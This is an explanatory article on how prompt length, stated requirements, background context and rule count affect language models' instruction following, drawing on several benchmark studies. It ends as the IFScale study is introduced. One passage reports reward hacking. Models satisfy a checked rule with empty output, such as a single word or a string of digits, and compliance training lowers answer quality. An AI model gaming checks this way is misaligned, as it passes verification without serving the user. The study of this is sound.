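# How prompt length and added context affect instruction following in language models

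## Prompts, context and constraints: the basic terms and measures

A language model is a program that writes text in response to text. The text a person gives it is the prompt, and instruction following is the degree to which the output matches what the prompt asks for. People who are unhappy with an output tend to lengthen the prompt by adding rules, pasting in background material, or explaining themselves over several more messages. Sometimes this helps, sometimes it changes nothing, and sometimes the model starts breaking a rule it had followed before. Since about 2023, researchers have run many experiments to find out when each of these happens.

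### One request, several ways to grow

A shop owner might ask a language model to write a product description for a steel water bottle in at most 80 words. She can add requirements, such as mentioning the warranty and avoiding exclamation marks, or facts the model needs, such as the bottle's capacity and weight. She can also paste in text that has no bearing on the description, such as the shop's returns policy (padding), or text that looks relevant but should not affect the answer, such as the data sheet for a different bottle (a distractor). Or she can give the 80-word limit near the start of an hour's chat about other products and ask for the description at the end.

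All of these lengthen the model's input but have little else in common. A new requirement narrows the set of acceptable answers. The bottle's capacity gives the model a fact it might otherwise have guessed. The returns policy does neither, but it can separate the word limit from the point where the model starts writing. The hour of chat can do that too, and it adds the model's own earlier descriptions to the input, some of which may be well over 80 words.

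Many kinds of text can make a prompt longer, so a claim that longer prompts help or hurt means little without knowing what was added. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes this point more cautiously in its documentation page *Context windows*, writing that more context "isn't automatically better". It adds that its models' gains on long-input tests depend on what the context contains as well as on how much fits.

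### The vocabulary

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Coursera's *Context window* equates a million tokens with about 750,000 words. A model's context is everything it can read when it produces its next output, including instructions, documents, earlier messages and the results of any tools it has used. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Anthropic counts the response in that total, so a very long prompt leaves less room for the answer.

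Several people usually contribute to the context. A developer or operator places a system prompt before the conversation, and the person using the product may never read it. In the coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic loads the system prompt first and tells users "You never see it". The tool also adds notes from earlier sessions and details of the user's machine to the context. The user message is what the person then types. When the system prompt and user message conflict, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the developer's message precedence. If a marketplace's system prompt bans prices from listings, a model that follows this policy leaves the price out even when the shop owner asks for it.

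An instruction is any text that tells the model what to do. Some instructions set the task, such as "Write a product description". Others, such as "At most 80 words", limit how the model may carry out the task, and these are called constraints or rules. In some of the best-known tests, "instructions" refers only to constraints. Intent is what the user wants from the output, whether or not the prompt says it. Each property the user wants is a requirement, which becomes a constraint once the user writes it down as a rule.

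The last term is compaction. When a long conversation approaches the limit of the context window, software can replace the older messages with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes. Anthropic names compaction as the primary strategy for long-running conversations. The summary may not include the 80-word limit.

### Unstated intent, broken rules and empty obedience

An output can disappoint for quite different reasons, and it's easy to blame the wrong one.

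Suppose the shop sells mainly to parents of schoolchildren, and the owner wants a description that appeals to them but doesn't say so in her prompt. The model writes a 74-word description for mountaineers. The description would get full marks on a compliance check because it follows every instruction in the prompt, but it isn't what she wanted. Here the obvious fix is a longer prompt that states the audience.

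Breaking a rule is a different problem from lacking information, because the prompt already states the rule. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The prompt asked for a blog post about sleep and set five rules. One rule required exactly two bullet points, but the answer has at least four.

Some outputs obey every rule and still fail to do the job. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) split each prompt into a request and its constraints. A program checked the constraints, and three judge models (language models that grade other models' answers) rated how well the output answered the request on a scale from 1 to 10. Given one request alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantive explanation and scored 9.33. With an added rule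 that the answer contain exactly five numbers, it returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which satisfied the rule but scored 2.00. Another prompt asked for an explanation of a piece of code without using any word more than five times. A small model that the researchers had trained on rule compliance satisfied this rule by replying with the single word "config".

These cases fit a wider pattern. Across the frontier models that Yoon and colleagues compared, higher compliance tended to go with lower answer quality, although all the models they tested without the added rules answered the requests well. When the researchers trained five small model configurations by rewarding them only for each rule that a program found satisfied, average compliance rose from 27 to 45 out of 100 and average quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The quality scores come from judge models, which have weaknesses of their own,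 but the problem with "config" is clear without them.

Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, draws the same distinction using a 35-word limit on explanations of scientific concepts, and finds only a weak correlation between keeping to the limit and getting the concept right. The figures may be unreliable because judge models counted the words and the list of tested models differs between parts of the paper. The distinction still seems sound, and it means that a compliance score measures only whether a response breaks the stated rules, not whether it meets the user's unstated intent or says anything useful.

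### How researchers measure compliance

A few lines of code can check some rules, for example by counting words, looking for a comma, or testing whether the output is valid JSON (a standard data format). *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built entirely from such rules. Each of its 541 prompts attaches one or more rules, drawn from 25 types, to an ordinary writing task. IFEval leaves out requests like "write with a funny tone" because two readers could disagree about whether an answer complies. Most later work with program-checked rules builds on it.

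Even these checks are approximate. If a rule says to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting marks can make a plain text match fail, and the program records a violation where a human reader would not. Zhou and colleagues therefore report both a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program checks eight versions of each response, covering every combination of keeping or removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the response if any version passes. The loose score accepts the bold postscript, but it also accepts some answers that are too long, because removing an opening line like "Sure, here it is:" brings them under the limit. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues treat it as a complement to the strict score.

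Once each rule has a verdict, there are two ways to add the verdicts up. Take $m$ responses, each to a prompt with $n$ rules, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if response $i$ obeys rule $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{per-rule compliance}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_{ij},\qquad \text{perfect-response rate}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n}s_{ij}.$$

Per-rule compliance is the share of individual rules that the model obeyed. In the perfect-response rate a single violation turns the whole product to zero, so only responses that obey everything count. (Zhou and colleagues call the two instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy.)

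Per-rule compliance, the share of rules followed, can differ widely from the perfect-response rate, the share of responses that follow every rule. If ten responses to prompts with ten rules each break exactly one rule apiece, per-rule compliance is 90% and the perfect-response rate is zero. If one response breaks all ten rules and the other nine break none, both figures are 90%. Which measure matters depends on the use. The perfect-response rate matters to a marketplace that rejects any listing with a violation, while per-rule compliance matters more to an editor who will fix the draft anyway.

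Comparing perfect-response rates across prompts with different numbers of rules can also mislead, because the rate drops as rules are added even if the model follows each rule as reliably as before. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, with independent failures, will follow all of ten rules in only about 60% of responses ($0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$). Real models also tend to fail more often on each rule as the list grows, and only the per-rule rate can separate that decline from the effect of multiplying probabilities. With ten rules, Harada and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 0.85 per rule and 0.21 for perfect responses, close to the 0.20 that multiplication alone would predict.

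### Checking by program or by judge model

No script can reliably tell whether a product description sounds friendly. For rules like this, which are common, researchers give a judge model the rule and the response and ask whether the response complies. Judge models are inexpensive and flexible, but they can be badly wrong.

Harada and colleagues tested this on rules that a program can check, so they knew the right answers. With five rules per prompt, the program marked 0.574 of responses as perfect and a GPT-4o judge marked 0.815. With ten rules, the program marked 0.213 and the judge 0.657, about three times as many. The program's figures match GPT-4o's own scores elsewhere in the paper, so the judge was apparently grading answers from its own model. That may account for part of the gap, since *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o favoured GPT-4o's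 answers and Gemini favoured Gemini's.

The size of the gap makes sense because a response that breaks just one of ten rules counts as a failure, and if the judge misses that one violation, it counts the response as a success. The gap also grows with the number of rules. From five rules to ten, the perfect-response rate fell by 0.36 as measured by the program and by 0.16 as measured by the judge, so anyone relying on this judge would have missed more than half of the decline.

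Judges newer than GPT-4o are also lenient. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 653 constraints that human annotators had labelled as met, partly met or broken. The judges agreed with the human labels on 77% to 86% of constraints, but 555 of the 653 constraints were met, so a judge that always answered "met" would have scored 85%. The tested judges do catch violations that such a judge would miss, but they labelled partly met constraints as met more often than as partly met. When Lee and colleagues ran the same judgement five times, the commercial models changed their verdict on between 3% and 15% of constraints.

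Judges can also be too strict. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of rule-following in long conversations, validates its judges on answers that models generated specifically to satisfy or violate a constraint. Kutomanov reports that its judge rejected 11.5% of the answers that complied.

The comparison is similar outside writing tasks. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which covers models that operate desktop software, a checking program matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a judge model matched them on 95. The judge worked from screenshots, but the program could inspect the final state of the application.

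The sensible policy is to check rules with a program wherever possible and use judge models for the rest. *The Stability Trap* (2026) recommends this split, with judges for qualities such as tone and plain text search to check whether the output mentions a given name. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses a version of this split, in which programs check formatting and wording and a judge model checks meaning. On a sample of 250 responses, the judge's agreement with two human experts was 0.82.

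### What an experiment must hold fixed

To measure the effect of prompt length, an experimenter has to change the length and keep everything else the same. This is hard because adding text nearly always changes something else about the prompt.

To measure the effect of adding rules to a prompt, the task has to stay the same. IFEval pairs different numbers of rules with different writing tasks, so a lower score on prompts with three rules could come from harder tasks. Harada and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each of 216 tasks with different numbers of rules, from one to ten.

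The rules must also stay the same or, when a study varies their number, be comparable in difficulty and compatible with each other. Difficulty varies a lot. Given one rule at a time, GPT-4o always included a title when told to but met one kind of character-count rule only 62% of the time, so the effect of adding more counting rules to a longer list would look like an effect of the list's length. Some rules also exclude each other, so Harada and colleagues mapped the conflicts in advance to avoid impossible combinations. Kutomanov objects that this isn't enough, because compatible rules still apply to one shared text. Each new rule narrows the ways of satisfying the others, so the task gets harder as the list grows. Kutomanov instead uses rules that swap one word for another in meaningless text, where no rule can interfere with another. This isolates the number of rules, but the task resembles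 nothing anyone asks a model to do.

Position is the easiest condition to overlook. In a study by Liu and colleagues that Kutomanov reviews, models answered questions about a set of documents best when the relevant item was at the very beginning or very end of the input. Pasting the returns policy above the 80-word limit moves the limit away from the beginning, while pasting it below moves the limit away from the end. No arrangement keeps both distances constant, so a careful experimenter fixes one and then repeats the test with the other fixed.

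The information in the prompt also has to stay constant, unless the experiment is testing the effect of information. Baxi kept the 35-word limit and varied the prompt from about two words to about 135, but the longer prompts also explained more, so any difference in the results could be due to length, content or both. Padding the prompt avoids this problem if the padding contains no useful information.

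The checker has to be equally accurate at every length. If a judge model makes more mistakes on long conversations than on short ones, the extra mistakes will look like a decline in the tested model's compliance. Kutomanov raises this problem about *SEQUOR*, where the judge's false rejection rate of 11.5% is about as large as the drop in compliance measured over 50 turns with a single constraint, and where it's impossible to tell from the data whether the judge's error rate rises as the conversation gets longer.

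## Stating what the user left unsaid

The shop owner who got a description for mountaineers had written an underspecified prompt, one that leaves out something the user cares about. She can easily add the audience, but the effect of listing everything else she wants is less obvious, because the list is long and a model will do many of the things on it unasked.

### Sixty requirements, half of them stated

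Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied three tasks that companies already give to language models: explaining code, advising on a trip and writing a product description. For each task, they collected 20 plausible requirements. Some came from published prompts, some from GPT-4o's suggestions about what could go wrong, and some from GPT-4o's critique of answers by smaller models. Three people then reviewed these requirements, and each requirement stayed on the list if at least one person marked it as important. The list for product descriptions includes a minimum length, a mention of the package contents and a ban on phrases like "click add to cart". Across the three tasks, 40% of the requirements are conditional, meaning they apply only to some inputs. For example, visa rules matter only for a trip abroad.

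Each prompt in the main experiment stated 10 of the 20 requirements and left out the other 10. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. Because every prompt stated the same number of requirements, differences in list length can't cause a gap between stated and unstated ones.

Every requirement also had its own validator, either a Python script or a judge model with a written checking plan. A human annotator reviewed 1,095 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them. The sample had equal numbers of passes and failures where possible, so a judge that approved everything would have done badly on it.

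Stating a requirement raised the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average across GPT-4o, o3-mini (an OpenAI reasoning model) and Llama 3.3 70B (an open model from Meta). The largest gain was 93.1 points. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so stating it could add almost nothing.

Which requirements did the models meet unasked? Mostly the ones that suit nearly any answer. For formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, the figure was 70.7%. For conditional requirements it was 22.9%, and it's easy to see why: nothing in a request for a July itinerary tells the model that this user wants a warning about the weather. Requirements taken from published prompts reached 65.2%, so developers had been spending many of their words on things the models did anyway. (They may have written some of those words for older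 models that did need them.)

No users rated the outputs, so the figures measure only compliance with the list. Still, the study is a careful measure of how much a model fills in by itself.

### Defaults that change with the model

The shop owner might reasonably leave out an instruction if the model meets the requirement without it, but Yang and colleagues give two reasons for caution.

How reliably a model meets an unstated requirement depends on the rest of the prompt. When researchers changed which other requirements a prompt stated, compliance with an unstated requirement varied with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated ones. Conflicts between requirements caused much of the variation for stated ones. Without the conflicting requirements, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but stayed above seven for unstated ones.

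Defaults can also change when the developer updates the model. The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most updates changed little or improved results, but 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text and 14% less likely to mention customer support. These changes would not trouble someone who reads each description before publishing it, but a shop that generates thousands overnight might not notice them for weeks.

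Noticing is harder than it sounds, and Yang and colleagues put a number on it. Let $p_{\text{relevant}}$ be the chance that a requirement applies to a given input, $p_{\text{violated}}$ the chance that the output then breaks it, and $p_{\text{noticed}}$ the chance that a reader spots the violation. To find the problem with probability $p_s$, someone has to read

$$N=\frac{\log(1-p_s)}{\log(1-p_{\text{relevant}}\,p_{\text{violated}}\,p_{\text{noticed}})}$$

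outputs, assuming that the outputs are independent. If a requirement applies to a fifth of inputs, the model breaks it half the time and the reader never misses a violation, a 95% chance of discovery takes 29 outputs. If the reader misses half of the violations, it takes 59. Few people read that many before they decide that a prompt works.

### Stating all of them

Stating every requirement instead of relying on the model's defaults can lower the share of requirements the model meets. With a single requirement in the prompt, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. The next section covers similar declines with much longer lists of rules.

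Some of the loss comes from requirements that conflict with each other. Yang and colleagues found that in 11.4% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered compliance with the other by more than five points. For example, asking for a code explanation that a near-beginner can follow conflicts with asking for a description of the error handling. But large drops also occurred without an obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with an instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points between the shortest list and the longest. The researchers attribute such cases to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once. That is a fair description, but it doesn't explain why compliance with the analogy instruction fell so much more than compliance with others.

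Yang and colleagues call the exhaustive prompt an anti-pattern, which seems a bit strong given their own numbers. In a follow-up on health advice and lesson planning, compliance fell from 95.0% with one requirement in the prompt to 78.5% with 19. Compliance with unstated requirements, in prompts that stated ten others, was only 59.5%. So models still followed a requirement in a long list much more often, on average, than one the prompt left out. The exhaustive prompt does worse than an ideal in which each requirement is the only one in its prompt, and it can also do worse than a well-chosen shorter list.

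To find such lists, the researchers treated each requirement as a switch. A prompt is then a string of ones and zeros, $r=(r_1,\dots,r_n)$, where $r_i=1$ means that the prompt states requirement $i$. They defined $f(r)$ as the average compliance with all the requirements, including the ones that the prompt leaves out, and searched for

$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\{0,1\}^n} f(r).$$

Counting the unstated requirements matters because otherwise the best prompt would state a single easy rule. The 19 switches allow over half a million possible prompts, so the researchers used a Bayesian search, which picks each prompt to try based on the results of earlier trials. It tried nine prompts per run on 30 example inputs, and the researchers then scored the best one on different inputs. They also tried two ways of rewriting the prompt. OpenAI's prompt optimizer rewrites a prompt without running it. A modified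 version of COPRO, an existing tool, runs each draft and uses the compliance scores to guide the next one. All the results below are for Llama 3.3, with the prompt's length in brackets.

| Prompt | Code explanation | Trip advice | Product description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 requirements, unedited | 75.4% (342 tokens) | 80.3% (299 tokens) | 83.5% (303 tokens) |
| Rewritten by OpenAI's optimizer | 77.4% (765 tokens) | 79.8% (1,233 tokens) | 84.5% (664 tokens) |
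| Selected requirements only | 77.3% (187 tokens) | 81.0% (170 tokens) | 92.2% (147 tokens) |
| Rewritten using compliance scores | 84.2% (337 tokens) | 81.1% (281 tokens) | 91.3% (220 tokens) |

OpenAI's optimizer made the prompts two to four times as long and changed compliance by at most two points. The selected lists were about half as long as the originals and did at least as well on every job, but only product descriptions improved much, and the gains on the other two were smaller than the variation between prompts. Rewriting with compliance scores helped on two of the three jobs. Those rewrites put the requirements in a more logical order, merged related ones and sometimes dropped a few, so they show that wording and order matter as well as selection.

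An average also gives every requirement the same weight. A search that maximises the average can drop a safety warning if that improves the results on two style requirements, which a person choosing by hand presumably wouldn't do.

### One prompt at three lengths

The three prompts below are illustrations with invented details about a water bottle, and they don't come from an experiment. The short version contains only the task.

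> Write a product description for our steel water bottle.

The selective version adds what the model has no way of knowing.

> Write a product description for our steel water bottle, in at most 80 words. The readers are parents buying for children aged 6 to 11. The bottle holds 500 ml, weighs 280 g and has a locking lid. Mention the two-year warranty. Do not claim that it keeps drinks cold, because it has a single wall.

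The exhaustive version keeps all of that and continues with requirements adapted from the product list that Yang and colleagues used.

> Write in English. Highlight the features and describe each one in detail. Use vivid language and avoid jargon. Give at least three benefits. Show the bottle in everyday use. Say what is in the package. Mention any personalisation options. Make the key facts easy to skim. Do not use Markdown or special characters. Do not compare the bottle with other brands. Keep a logical flow from introduction to conclusion. Do not tell the reader to click or buy. Write at least 500 characters.

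With the short prompt, the model has to leave out the capacity or make one up, and it may well write for mountaineers. The selective prompt fixes both problems. It also rules out the claim about cold drinks, which is common in bottle descriptions but would be false here.

Much of what the exhaustive prompt adds is harmless and probably useless, since a model given an English prompt will nearly always answer in English. Other additions cause problems. Eighty words of ordinary English are roughly 450 to 500 characters, so the new minimum length leaves almost no room below the old maximum. Three benefits, a scene from everyday life and a detailed account of every feature have to fit into the same 80 words. The ban on Markdown removes the easiest way to make text skimmable. The prompt also requires the package contents without listing them, so the model may invent an item, such as a cleaning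 brush.

To choose between the versions, the shop owner could run the selective prompt on a dozen products and check the results against the long list of requirements. If the outputs often break a requirement, she adds it to the prompt. She keeps the others on the list and checks again when the model changes, much as Yang and colleagues recommend. A requirement that would cause serious problems if broken, like the one about cold drinks, belongs in the prompt even if the model has met it every time so far.

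### What a research query leaves out

A bad product description wastes a minute of the shop owner's time. A deep research agent can waste more. It searches the web over many steps, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations, and the user may discover only at the end that the report answers a different question.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first studied what people leave out of their queries. Three junior researchers used an agent called DR Tulu for their own work over two weeks and rewrote a query whenever the answer missed what they wanted. In 176 cases, the final query contained information that the first one lacked. The first query lacked a limit on scope (such as a period or a population) in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer (such as a comparison or a format) in 33%. Some queries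 lacked more than one of these.

The team then used GPT-5.4 mini to remove the same kinds of information from complete queries in three existing benchmarks, and two of the researchers checked the results. DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools answered both the complete and the reduced queries. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every answer against the benchmark's criteria for the complete query, so the score reflects what the user originally wanted to know.

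Removing all three kinds of information cut the average score by 25.8% to 64.8%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, DR Tulu's score fell from 0.791 to 0.294. However, for this version, the rewriting model was instructed to remove "all the important details", so it could have removed more than those three kinds.

When only one kind of information was removed, scores fell most without scope limits or technical terms. On ResearchQA, DR Tulu scored 0.615 without scope limits and 0.565 without technical terms. Removing preferences usually lowered scores less, and the difference often wasn't statistically significant. I wouldn't conclude from this that preferences hardly matter.

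Only 27 of the 500 ResearchQA queries contained a preference that could be removed, compared with 274 that contained a scope limit. With so few pairs, a real loss can easily fail to reach statistical significance. The benchmarks' criteria may also barely cover format or intended readers, which would leave much of the damage unmeasured.

One query asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. When the rewrite left out the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In another case, the rewrite replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent", but the agent still covered the original materials and the score went up.

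Readers would see little sign in the reports that anything was wrong, because a report on the wrong kind of bleeding can still cite documents that support its claims. Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims attached to them, did not change significantly even when all three kinds of information were missing.

With all three kinds of information removed, GPT-5.4 asked the user a question in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer. More often, the agents showed no sign of noticing a gap, or stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, answer quality fell more in runs where the agent stated an assumption than in runs where it showed no sign of noticing a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when the query is so vague that any assumption is likely to be wrong.

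Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, found a similar pattern in 653 questions that people had posted with a picture on Korean websites. A typical question, about a fitting on a ceiling, was "How do I remove this?" The team rewrote each question to name the object and the setting. This raised GPT-5's score from 48.0% to 57.6% and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's from 21.2% to 43.0%. Web search didn't fully make up for the vague wording. GPT-5 with search scored 55.6% on the original questions, slightly below its score on the rewrites without search. In a pilot with 100 English questions, the gains from rewriting were smaller, between 3.2 and 6.6 points.

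However, these rewrites do more than state the user's intent. GPT-5.1 wrote them using the picture, with web search to confirm names, and human annotators corrected them. When a rewrite identifies the ceiling fitting or the video game, the model answering the question no longer has to do so, which was part of the test. This probably explains some of GPT-5 Nano's large gain.

### Adding background knowledge

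People also add background that doesn't say what they want, hoping the extra information will improve the answer. Liu, Wang and Willard (2025), in *Effects of Prompt Length on Domain-specific Tasks for Large Language Models*, tested this on nine specialist tasks, including detecting sarcasm, judging the sentiment of financial news and finding diseases in radiology reports. They compared default prompts from earlier papers with shorter and longer versions. The short prompts had less than half as many tokens as the defaults and usually just named the task, while the long ones had at least twice as many as the defaults and added background knowledge.

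Long prompts had higher F1 scores than the default prompts on all nine tasks, by 0.01 to 0.08, and short prompts had lower scores on all nine, by 0.01 to 0.09. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds).

Long prompts did better on all nine tasks, which is some evidence in their favor, but the study can't show that background knowledge was the cause, because the long prompts also contained more requirements and experimental conditions. The description of the experiment doesn't name the model. The figures for one task, classifying the intent behind search queries, are impossible. They combine a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.10 with an F1 of 0.84, but F1 can't exceed the average of precision and recall, which is 0.29. That task also has the largest gain for long prompts, and the gains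 on the other eight range from 0.01 to 0.07.

More context of the same kind can also make very little difference. In a side experiment for *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark on turning scientific papers into policy briefs, 13 models predicted the next sentence of a passage from the two, three or four sentences before it. Going from two sentences to four raised six models' scores and lowered the other seven's. Llama 3.3 gained the most, about ten points, but the test had only 50 items and the margins of error on its scores were around eight points.

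The effects in both studies may have been small because the prompts already contained most of what the model needed. A request for the sentiment of a news item, for example, includes the item and names the task. The tonsillectomy query, by contrast, left out a detail that determined what the answer should be about.

### Shortening the prompt around a fixed word limit

Baxi's experiment with the 35-word limit tested prompt length by shortening the prompt while keeping the rule. For each concept, such as recursion or impressionism, GPT-5.1 compressed a full prompt of about 135 words into versions of roughly 69, 27, 13 and 2 words. It was instructed to keep the word limit and cut the context and examples.

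Three judge models scored each answer out of ten, separately for constraint compliance and semantic accuracy. For compliance, an answer of exactly 35 words received 10, one within three words of the target received 8 or 9, and one more than 15 words off received at most 3. Semantic accuracy measured whether the explanation was correct and complete.

Compliance followed a U shape. It averaged 8.12 with the two-word prompts, fell to 6.54 at 27 words and recovered to 8.03 at 135. Baxi reports this shape in 70 of 72 combinations of model and concept. Accuracy rose slightly as the prompts got longer, without a dip. Because of the dip in compliance, Baxi advises against prompts of 20 to 35 words, but only one of the five lengths lies in that range. The nearest others are 13 and 69 words (a chart in the paper labels them 5 and 61), so the experiment can't show where the bad range begins or ends.

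Baxi explains the dip by the salience of the limit, meaning how much it stands out from the rest of the prompt. In the full prompt, the limit is explicit and repeated. On this account, a two-word prompt doesn't need the limit because it already suggests a short answer. A 27-word prompt has enough content to invite a full explanation, and the limit doesn't stand out from it. Baxi attributes the pull towards long, helpful answers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stage in which models learn to produce answers that people prefer.

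Baxi tested this with an ablation, which removes a suspected cause to see whether the effect goes away. Baxi removed system-prompt phrases encouraging "comprehensive", "detailed" and "helpful" responses, then reran the 27-word prompts. Compliance improved in 71 of 72 cases and was perfect in 57. Baxi concludes that the training is the dominant cause of the violations.

The ablation changed only the system prompt, not the models' training. The original system prompt included an instruction to give comprehensive answers, while the task limited them to 35 words. Removing one of these conflicting instructions made the other easier to follow, which is useful to know but not very surprising. The ablation also can't explain why the 27-word prompts did worse than shorter and longer ones, because it covered only the 27-word prompts.

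The numbers are also inconsistent. Before the change, the models in the ablation averaged about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score for the same prompt length in the main experiment is 6.54 out of 10. The paper's example of near-perfect compliance after the change is a 24-word answer, which would score 4 or 5 out of 10 on Baxi's own scale.

Compression also changed the content of the prompts, most severely in the shortest ones. A two-word prompt can't name a concept and also ask for exactly 35 words. If the limit appeared only in the compressed prompt, the models that received two words had no limit to follow, and it would be strange for their responses to come so close to 35 words by chance. The description of the ablation suggests that the limit may have been in the system prompt. In that case compression didn't change it, and it's hard to see how the 27-word prompts could have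 made the models overlook it.

The 135-word prompts both repeated the limit and explained more, and either change could have raised compliance. The extra information seems to have had some effect, because accuracy rose most for concepts such as impressionism and the harm principle and barely changed for formal concepts such as recursion, for which the models presumably needed little explanation.

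A more direct test of salience would hold the prompt at 27 words and make the limit more prominent. Baxi predicts that writing "EXACTLY 35 WORDS" in capitals would improve compliance at that prompt length by 30% to 40%, but didn't test this.

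## Adding more rules to one prompt

If a model follows each of $n$ rules with probability $p$, and failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability $p^n$. At $p=0.95$, the chance of a perfect response is about 60% with 10 rules, 36% with 20, and 1.7% with 80, even though the average response to the 80-rule prompt would break only four rules. For half the responses to that prompt to be perfect, $p$ would have to be above 0.991.

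$p$ can also fall as the list grows, as it did when Yang and colleagues went from one stated requirement to 19. If $p$ falls, cutting or splitting the list should improve compliance with every rule left in it. If $p$ holds steady, a shorter list won't improve compliance with the remaining rules, and it is more practical to find and fix the few violations afterwards.

### Ten rules on the same task

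Harada and colleagues measured GPT-4o's per-rule compliance at 94% with one rule and 85% with ten. If it had stayed at 94% with ten rules, about 54% of responses would have followed all ten ($0.94^{10}$), but only 21% did. Compounding over ten rules therefore explains the drop from 94% to 54%, and lower per-rule compliance explains most of the further drop to 21%.

The table repeats the calculation for five of the models they tested.

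| Model | Per-rule compliance, 1 rule | Per-rule compliance, 10 rules | Perfect responses expected from the 1-rule rate | Perfect responses expected from the 10-rule rate | Perfect responses observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
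| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Three of these models score nearly the same with one rule but far apart with ten. The difference doesn't show up on general benchmarks either. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B score within a point of each other on IFEval, where most prompts have only one or two rules.

Averages like these could mislead if the ten-rule prompts happened to contain harder rules. Harada and colleagues avoided this problem by also making predictions from the success rates of the specific rules in each prompt. Their predictions for ten rules were off by an average of 0.34 across six models when based on rates from single-rule prompts, and by 0.02 when based on rates from ten-rule prompts. So failures within a response behave roughly as if they were independent, and the per-rule success rate does fall as rules are added.

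A logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) based only on the number of rules predicted the share of perfect responses to within about 0.1, even for combinations of rules not used to fit it. Around 500 test responses were enough for the fit. The regression was less accurate for longer lists than those it was fitted on: when fitted on prompts with up to five rules, its predictions for ten rules were off by 0.15 on average. It also relies on new prompts drawing from the same pool of rules. A list made up mostly of counting rules, which are hard for GPT-4o even one at a time, would presumably produce fewer perfect responses than predicted.

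The same team's coding benchmark, StyleMBPP, shows how much a single rule can lower full compliance. It pairs 500 short Python problems with as many as six style rules, such as including the MIT License notice and keeping every line within 79 characters. With all six rules, GPT-4o wrote fully compliant code 68% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 13% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1%. Claude's compliance still averaged 80% per rule. If it had followed each rule independently at that rate, about 26% of its responses would have been fully compliant. Its score was much lower mainly because of the line-length rule, which it followed 97% of the time when that was the only rule but 2% of the time alongside the other five. Gemini's compliance with the same rule fell from 99% to 20%.

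The licence notice may plausibly explain why the model follows such an easy rule much less often when other rules are added. The notice adds a block of legal text whose lines are often close to 79 characters long, and a prompt with only the line-length rule doesn't ask for it. Harada and colleagues don't report a test of this explanation. If it's right, the line-length rule became harder to follow because of another rule, not because the model lost track of it in a longer list. The share of programs that passed their tests stayed fairly stable as style rules were added.

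Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, mostly did better. DeepSeek-R1 went through the rules one by one in its reasoning and planned for each, and it followed all ten writing rules twice as often as DeepSeek-V3 (0.38 against 0.19). Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 0.53 to 0.78. The advantage was less consistent for code. With six style rules, o3-mini at high effort scored 0.37, well below GPT-4o's 0.68.

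### Up to 500 keywords

Some companies' prompts contain many more than ten rules. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested up to 500 in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*. Their benchmark, IFScale, asks a model to write a business report, and every rule has the form "Include the exact word" followed by a keyword. The keywords come from annual reports that American companies file with the financial regulator. Each of 20 models wrote five reports at every list length from 10 to 500 rules, in steps of ten, and a program searched the reports for the keywords.

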